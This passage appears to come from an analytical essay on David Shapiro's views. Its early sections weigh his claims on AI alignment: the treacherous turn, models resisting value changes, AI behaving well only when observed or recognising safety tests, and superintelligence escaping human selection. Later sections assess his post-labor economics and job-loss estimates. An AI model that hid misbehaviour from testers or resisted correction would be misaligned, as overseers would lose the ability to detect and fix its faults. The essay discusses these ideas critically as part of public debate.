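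The second was that alignment is difficult or impossible. Shapiro pointed to the safety research that companies and universities were publishing, and described existing AI as highly corrigible, meaning easy for people to correct. Two months earlier, he had welcomed a finding by the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, that larger models develop coherent values and resist attempts to change them. He had argued that coherence would lead AI towards beneficial values, so resistance might be good. Either position is defensible alone, but they conflict, because a model that resists changes to its values is not highly corrigible.

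The third was that anyone can predict the nature of technology that does not exist yet. Shapiro called such predictions science fiction. He had a point, since few early safety writers expected language models to be the main route to general AI. Six days later, he published his own four-step scenario in which superintelligence takes over government by 2027 and improves it. He meant it as an optimistic alternative, but it required at least as much guesswork about future machines.

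Shapiro also misdescribed one of his opponents' central arguments, the treacherous turn, as the idea that an AI will one day wake up and change its mind. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version, the AI's goals never change. A system with the wrong goals behaves well while it is weak, because people would otherwise correct it or shut it down, and stops behaving well once they no longer can. Asking a chatbot whether it cares about human life can't show who is right, because both he and his opponents expect it to say yes.

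This is the advocates' best argument against him, and it does not depend on the AI being malicious. *The Problem* locates the danger in building a superintelligence with the wrong goals, whatever they are. Shapiro could fairly respond that a theory that predicts good behaviour until disaster is hard to test. Researchers try to test it by putting models in situations where they might gain from misbehaving, but he dismissed those experiments as artificial. That leaves only failures in ordinary use as evidence, and the first such failure of a superintelligence might come too late to learn from.

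In October 2024, Shapiro had also suggested that alignment might be unnecessary because system design, monitoring and regulation could keep AI safe. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the group behind AI 2027 (the AI Futures Project), disputes a similar claim, made in an essay by other writers, that control without alignment is enough. It also objects to classing some risks as speculative and then giving them low priority.

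### AI as a domesticated animal

In February 2026, Shapiro's *The "Domestication Hypothesis" of Artificial Intelligence* set out a theory of why models would stay cooperative. He argued that wolves became dogs because people fed and kept the friendly, useful ones. In his analogy, a model trained only to predict text is the wolf. Further training makes it helpful, and customers then favour models that are useful, cheap and fast, that seem to want to be used, and that don't lecture or refuse needlessly. Developers who ignore these preferences lose business, so each generation of models is a little tamer than the last.

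Shapiro concluded that the control problem would never appear. He argued that thousands of model generations lie between today's AI and superintelligence, and that selection would remove the tendency to pursue independent goals before any system was able to act on it. He also expected competing models to check one another, so that no single system could escape on its own.

*The Selfish Machine*, a paper on natural selection and advanced AI, gives the first part of this some support. It argues that even a ruthless market need not favour selfish AI, because the people doing the selecting have foresight and can choose docile systems. But it also warns that superintelligent AI that went "feral" and reproduced without human supervision could gravely endanger human societies. Shapiro's theory requires people to remain in charge of selection, and part of the control problem is whether they can when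 the AI is more intelligent than they are, a difficulty dog breeders never faced.

People can also select only for what they notice. An obedient model and one that behaves well only under observation may look the same to a customer. A 2024 version of Shapiro's theory included scientists among the groups that would shape superintelligence. The 2026 version lists individual users, businesses, armed forces and governments, but leaves out scientists, the group most likely to look for hidden faults. Shapiro also wanted autonomous agents to work like a heating system, silently and with few requests for permission, which would give their owners less to notice. Earlier that month he had recommended building values into agents because most of them would never deal with a person.

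In a science fiction novella from April 2025, Shapiro imagined a benevolent superintelligence that slowly drifts from its purpose after people stop auditing it and eventually kills humanity. He considered such drift more plausible than the sudden takeover in AI 2027, but still unlikely, partly because he expected people to keep scrutinising their machines.

The theory also reverses his view of competition. In 2023 he saw competition as the danger because it made developers trade safety for speed, but in 2026 he called competition among AI lineages "the engine of adaptation". Both views can be right, depending on the fault. Customers quickly abandon an agent that deletes their files, so the market corrects that problem. A rare catastrophe produces no complaints until it happens, and a developer who spends money to prevent one may lose sales in the meantime. Pressure to reduce refusals could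 also add to the bioweapons risk that worried Shapiro in 2024, since many questions about dangerous biology are lawful to ask.

Safety tests may not settle the question, because a newer model that misbehaves less in them could be better behaved in general or just better at recognising tests.

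## Post-labor economics and who took it up

Shapiro's most popular video, "Post AGI Economics", is about jobs. Students' questions at a talk he gave at Clemson University prompted the video, which he uploaded in November 2023. In his July 2025 overview, *Understanding Post-Labor Economics in Six Easy Steps*, he advised readers to skip it because it was "horribly out of date". A mirror site's page for a video titled *post labor economics* shows 512,000 plays about seven months after posting. This may be the same video under another title, though only the subject and a rough date connect them. If so, it drew about five times as many plays as the channel had subscribers when the video was posted.

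In a post-labor economy, households would live mainly on income from ownership and transfers. Shapiro presents it as the end of a chain of events that has already begun.

### From cheaper machines to lost leverage

Shapiro says people have four things to sell at work: strength, dexterity, cognition and empathy. He treats other talents as combinations of these, so creativity is cognition plus empathy. He argues that once a machine is better, faster, cheaper and safer than a person at a task, paying the person stops making sense, and firms that keep doing so will lose business to competitors that automate. On The Jim Rutt Show, he estimated the cost of a humanoid robot's labour at one to three dollars an hour, with the purchase price spread over its working life.

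Wages then fall, even for people whose jobs are safe. A programmer who loses work can retrain as a heating technician, but if thousands do the same, heating technicians earn less too. Workers are also customers, so lower wages mean lower sales and more layoffs. Each firm gains by cutting its wage bill, but all firms need customers who earn money. Shapiro calls this the economic agency paradox.

The last step in the argument is that workers lose political power when their labour is no longer needed, because they have won concessions from employers and governments by being able to refuse to work. Shapiro's historical example is the Black Death, which made labour scarce in western Europe, raised wages and loosened feudal obligations. He adds that serfdom grew harsher in eastern Europe. Scarce workers gained little where landlords had the force to tie them to the land. If bargaining power depends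 on law and force as well as on being needed, people might keep some of it after employers stop needing them.

The step about customers is open to dispute. Money that a firm saves on wages goes to its owners, or to its customers through lower prices. Total spending falls only if the people who receive the money neither spend nor invest it, and owners could invest it in more machines. The economist Anton Korinek says in his talk *The Economics of Transformative AI* that the economy can run perfectly well "of the machines, by the machines, and for the machines".

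Shapiro tells business readers that capitalism needs customers, which would give owners a selfish reason to share. If Korinek is right, that reason is weak and the loss of leverage is the greater danger. Shapiro has moved toward this view. According to Personal Learnings, he argued in January 2026 that the real threat from automation was lost bargaining power, not lost income.

Shapiro expects some paid work to survive. *Post-Labor Economics Explained in 8 Minutes*, his summary from February 2026, describes two kinds: work that customers want a human to do, such as performing at a concert, and work that the law reserves for someone who can be sued, dismissed or jailed. A month earlier, he had estimated that 12–15% of people would remain in the labour force, down from about 62% in 2025. He reasoned that the surviving jobs would compete for human attention, which does not grow as machines become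 more productive.

### Replacing a wage with capital

Household income comes from wages, property or government transfers. If wages shrink, the other two have to grow, and Shapiro prefers property. He wants transfers such as a basic income to serve as a floor, because a government can cut or end them and because very large transfers distort prices and invite corruption. Above that floor he would put public wealth funds that pay dividends to citizens, then cooperatives, trusts and employee ownership, then ordinary private investments, and finally whatever wages remain.

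An invented household shows how much capital this would take. Suppose it has an income of $60,000, made up of $45,000 in wages, $3,000 from property and $12,000 in transfers. If its wages halve, it loses $22,500 a year. To replace that from investments returning 4%, it needs

$22,500 / 0.04 = $562,500

A household that saved $6,000 a year at the same return would take about 40 years to build up $562,500. Shapiro also favours "baby bonds", which give each child some capital at birth, but a single grant would have to be about $278,000 to reach that sum by the child's eighteenth birthday. For all roughly 130 million American households, the total is $73 trillion, not far below the $80 trillion that Shapiro says baby boomers own. Higher profits from automation could reduce the amount needed, since an 8% return would halve it. But investors who expect higher profits bid up share prices, so households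 that buy later may not get that return.

Public funds would spare families from having to save, but existing ones pay far less than a wage. Shapiro's main American example is Alaska's oil-financed fund, which by his figure pays each resident $1,702 a year. A family of four would receive $6,808, or 30% of what the example household lost. His objection to transfers also partly applies to public funds, because a legislature that can cut a benefit can usually cut a dividend too, while shares in a family's own name are harder to take away.

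Employee ownership has a different weakness because it gives shares to people with jobs, and Shapiro expects companies to end up with almost no employees. It could help workers who get shares before their employer automates, but it would do nothing for a graduate who never finds a job. Community ownership avoids this problem because residents qualify without a job.

Jim Rutt, a former chief executive of the internet company Network Solutions, pressed Shapiro on who would pay for basic income if nobody had a job. Shapiro suggested taxes on land, automation and wealth. He also suggested creating some new money, since mass job loss would push prices down. He thought there would be plenty of wealth and that dividing it would be the hard part. Rutt replied that most of the money would have to come from capital, and imagined a national trust owning 60% of any company with a billion dollars in revenue,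 with private managers still running the company. He also warned that any such rule had to be nationwide, because companies could leave a state that tried it alone.

### An index of where income comes from

Shapiro wants governments to track the change with an Economic Agency Index, which divides income into the same three sources. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis already publishes the necessary data down to the level of counties. For the invented household, the index would look like this:

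| | Income | Wages | Property | Transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $60,000 | 75% | 5% | 20% |
| Wages halve and nothing replaces them | $37,500 | 60% | 8% | 32% |
| Transfers replace the lost wages | $60,000 | 37.5% | 5% | 57.5% |
| Property income replaces them | $60,000 | 37.5% | 42.5% | 20% |

Shapiro would regard the third outcome as a warning and the fourth as success. The index distinguishes them well, whereas a figure for total income could not. Its main limitation appears in the second row, where the share from property rises from 5% to 8% although the household has gained no property, so the percentages need dollar amounts beside them. A county with many retirees could also look like one that had lost its jobs to machines, because retirees live on transfers and property too.

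A few very rich residents can also distort a county's figures, so Shapiro proposed a second measure, the Inclusive Capital Income Ratio, which shows how much income from capital reaches the typical household. His first version of the index, in November 2024, had five components, including people's control over their time and their power to get grievances addressed. The later version leaves out most of what he means by agency, but anyone can calculate it.

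To make up for the lost leverage, he proposes public records and digital identities on blockchains (shared ledgers that no single party can secretly alter), payment systems that governments cannot block, and voting by software. Rutt liked the aim but distrusted the existing designs, which he thought small groups could easily hijack, and wanted trials in ten towns before anyone attempted more. Even proof on a ledger that someone is owed a dividend can't make a government or company pay it. In January 2026, Shapiro made the more practical suggestion that a basic income would let people afford to boycott and protest together, much as a strike fund helps union members afford to strike.

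### Would people still have work?

The standard objection from economics is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from dividing up work even if one is better at everything. Suppose a machine does a bookkeeping job in one hour and a person needs ten. If an hour of the machine's time is worth $1,000 in drug research, its owner does better to leave it there and pay the person anything less than $100 an hour for the bookkeeping. So Shapiro is wrong that a machine's superiority is enough to make hiring people irrational, because the cost of using the machine includes the value of the other work it could have done.

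But the principle does not guarantee a decent wage. If manufacturers build so many machines that an extra hour of machine time costs only $5, the same person's bookkeeping is worth at most 50 cents an hour. How well people live then depends on how scarce machines remain. Shapiro told Rutt that robots would always need metals, batteries, chips and energy. He meant this as a warning against utopian talk of free goods, but it is also a reason to expect human work to keep some value.

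A second objection is that technology has repeatedly created work nobody foresaw, including Shapiro's own jobs as a cloud engineer and then a YouTuber. Shapiro answers that technology creates new goods and services, which led to new jobs only because there was no alternative to human workers. Korinek agrees that no economic law requires technology to create jobs. Shapiro's reply holds if machines can do any new task as well as the old ones. Until such machines exist, the historical pattern remains good evidence, and the case for a post-labor economy depends on forecasts of AI's abilities, which Shapiro has often got wrong.

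He also argues that labour has been in decline since the 1950s, but his evidence for this is selective. He points out that the share of American men aged 25 to 54 in the labour force fell from about 97% in 1953 to 89% in 2025. Over the same period the share of women of that age rose from around 40% to nearly 80%, so a larger share of men and women in this age group now works or looks for work than in 1953.

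His account of manufacturing has a similar problem. Shapiro attributes 87–88% of the factory jobs lost in the United States between 2000 and 2010 to automation rather than trade. Estimates like this generally compare actual employment with the number of workers the same output would have required at the old productivity. But productivity can rise without new machines, for example when imports drive the least efficient factories out of business. *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2016) estimates that competition from China eliminated 2.0 to 2.4 million American jobs between 1999 and 2011, including jobs outside manufacturing. Shapiro responds that container ships and the internet made offshoring possible. That makes technology a cause of the losses, but a factory that moves abroad still employs people, so offshoring is poor evidence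 that human labour is becoming unnecessary.

### Jobs lost to AI so far

Shapiro has published two estimates of 2025 job losses that are difficult to reconcile. On 1 August, he wrote in his newsletter that AI and automation had already eliminated 300,000 to 500,000 American jobs that year. Employers had explicitly blamed AI for fewer than 30,000 layoffs. In February 2026, he estimated that AI alone had eliminated 200,000 to 300,000 jobs in all of 2025. The narrower definition may explain part of the drop.

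Personal Learnings describes two ways he reached the later estimate. One started with layoffs above the normal level and subtracted those due to government cuts, tariffs and the technology industry's earlier overhiring. The other compared the growth of productivity with that of employment to find jobs that should have existed but didn't. The two methods gave the same range, which Shapiro took as confirmation. But both treat whatever is left over as the effect of AI, so a cause he overlooked could inflate both results. The United States has about 160 million jobs, so an error of 0.1% in the number expected would amount to 160,000 jobs.

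The best evidence of harm concerns young people. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) matched measures of AI exposure with records from ADP, a large payroll company (Brookings, *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*). It found that employment had fallen among 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed jobs but had kept growing for most other workers, according to a review by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025). The decline among the young is consistent with Shapiro's warning in May 2026 that companies were buying experienced judgement without training beginners. The growth among most other workers counts against widespread displacement, and the review judged that AI's overall effect on employment was probably small.

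SIEPR, Stanford University's institute for economic policy research, found little sign of any effect on unemployment. Since 2022 the rate had risen by 0.77 percentage points among workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. This finding is compatible with a loss of 200,000 to 300,000 jobs, which would be less than 0.2% of the total and too small to stand out in such a comparison. The survey SIEPR used also classifies unemployed people by their last job, so it cannot assign an occupation to graduates who have never had a job.

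Other figures fall in between. JBizNews' *AI Job Losses Show Up in Federal Data* reports that employment in 18 exposed occupations fell by 0.2% in the year to May 2025, while total employment grew by 0.8%. Without medical secretaries, who are still needed in the growing health sector, the fall was 1.6%. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026), from the asset manager Apollo, found slower real wage growth in exposed occupations since 2023, especially among the lowest paid, but no detectable loss of jobs. If that holds up, wage growth may slow before jobs disappear, and Shapiro could miss the early harm by looking at layoffs.

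Shapiro objects that sceptical research describes AI models already out of date by the time it appears. This is a fair criticism of studies that test particular tools, but less so of the SIEPR comparison, which runs into 2026. His own timetable is a better defence. In 2025 he expected a post-labor economy between 2040 and 2060, in keeping with his slow forecast for robots. Small effects now do not refute that prediction, but they do undercut his claims that the losses are already large.

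### Podcasts, newsletters and a Kickstarter

Rutt gave the ideas their most careful public discussion. He had read all six parts of Shapiro's series, about 250 pages, and he accepted the premise about labour but argued over the remedies. Shapiro had hardly converted him, though, because Rutt had been warning about a new feudalism since 2015.

Most of the other uptake has also come through interviews. Shapiro explained the theory on the London Futurists podcast, in *Post-labour economics, with David Shapiro*, and the hosts expected the subject to become more central to public discussion. *The End of Human Jobs*, in the newsletter Polyweb, calls its interview with him one of the most "mind-expanding" conversations its writer had had. The P2P Foundation's *David Shapiro on Decentralized Ownership as the New Social Contract* catalogues one of his videos in a wiki about shared ownership.

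A former banker wrote about post-labor economics in Mandy's World after hearing Shapiro on *Beyond Work*, an episode of the podcast Women Talkin' 'Bout AI. *Why Post-Labor Economics Should Be on Every Investor's Radar* applied the theory to her own investments. Shapiro argued in November 2025 that individuals cannot solve mass automation for themselves, but it is easy to see why a theory that recommends owning capital would appeal to investors.

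He has tried to turn this interest into a movement. On 30 December 2025 he launched Labor Zero, which aims to end the need for human labour, and from 17 March to 16 April 2026 he raised money on Kickstarter for a book, *Labor/Zero*. With 15 days left, PledgeBox's campaign-tracking page, *Labor/Zero*, showed 989 backers and $38,172, against a goal of $8,000. *AI Just Made Your Job Obsolete*, a company blog post, reports more than 1,000 backers by 14 April, and *The Post-Labor Revolution Has Begun*, from the same blog, gives a total of over $46,000. None of these figures comes directly from Kickstarter, but the campaign would have needed only a dozen more backers in two weeks to pass 1,000. At the average pledge of about $38, a total of $46,000 would imply roughly 1,200 backers.

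The blog calls this proof that the public is ready for a post-labor future. But if $46,000 is close to the final total, more than four-fifths of the money arrived in the first half of the campaign, which suggests only that most backers already followed Shapiro.

No economist, legislator or public institution is known to have adopted his framework or his index. Some politicians have proposed similar remedies, but that doesn't show they got them from him. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed taking half the equity of the leading AI companies for a public wealth fund. Shapiro criticised the plan in June 2026, arguing that it singled out the least profitable part of the industry and ignored chipmakers and data centre owners. The clearest borrowing is by Shapiro himself, who took his examples from funds and cooperatives that were operating long before he wrote about them.

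The main ideas are older still. Shapiro cites John Maynard Keynes, who imagined a 15-hour working week by 2030, and John Stuart Mill, who hoped that an economy without growth would leave people freer to live well. In *The Capitalist Manifesto* (1958), Louis Kelso and Mortimer Adler argued that as machines did more of the work, ordinary households would need to own capital. Kelso had created the first employee stock ownership plan in 1956, and Shapiro now recommends such plans. Frase, a writer on the politics of work, associates the left-wing case for basic income with Kathi Weeks and André Gorz, who wanted to make income depend less on work. In the 2010s, the historian James Livingston connected falling wages, weak demand and an exhausted work ethic. Shapiro added the alarm about AI, a simple vocabulary and a large YouTube audience.
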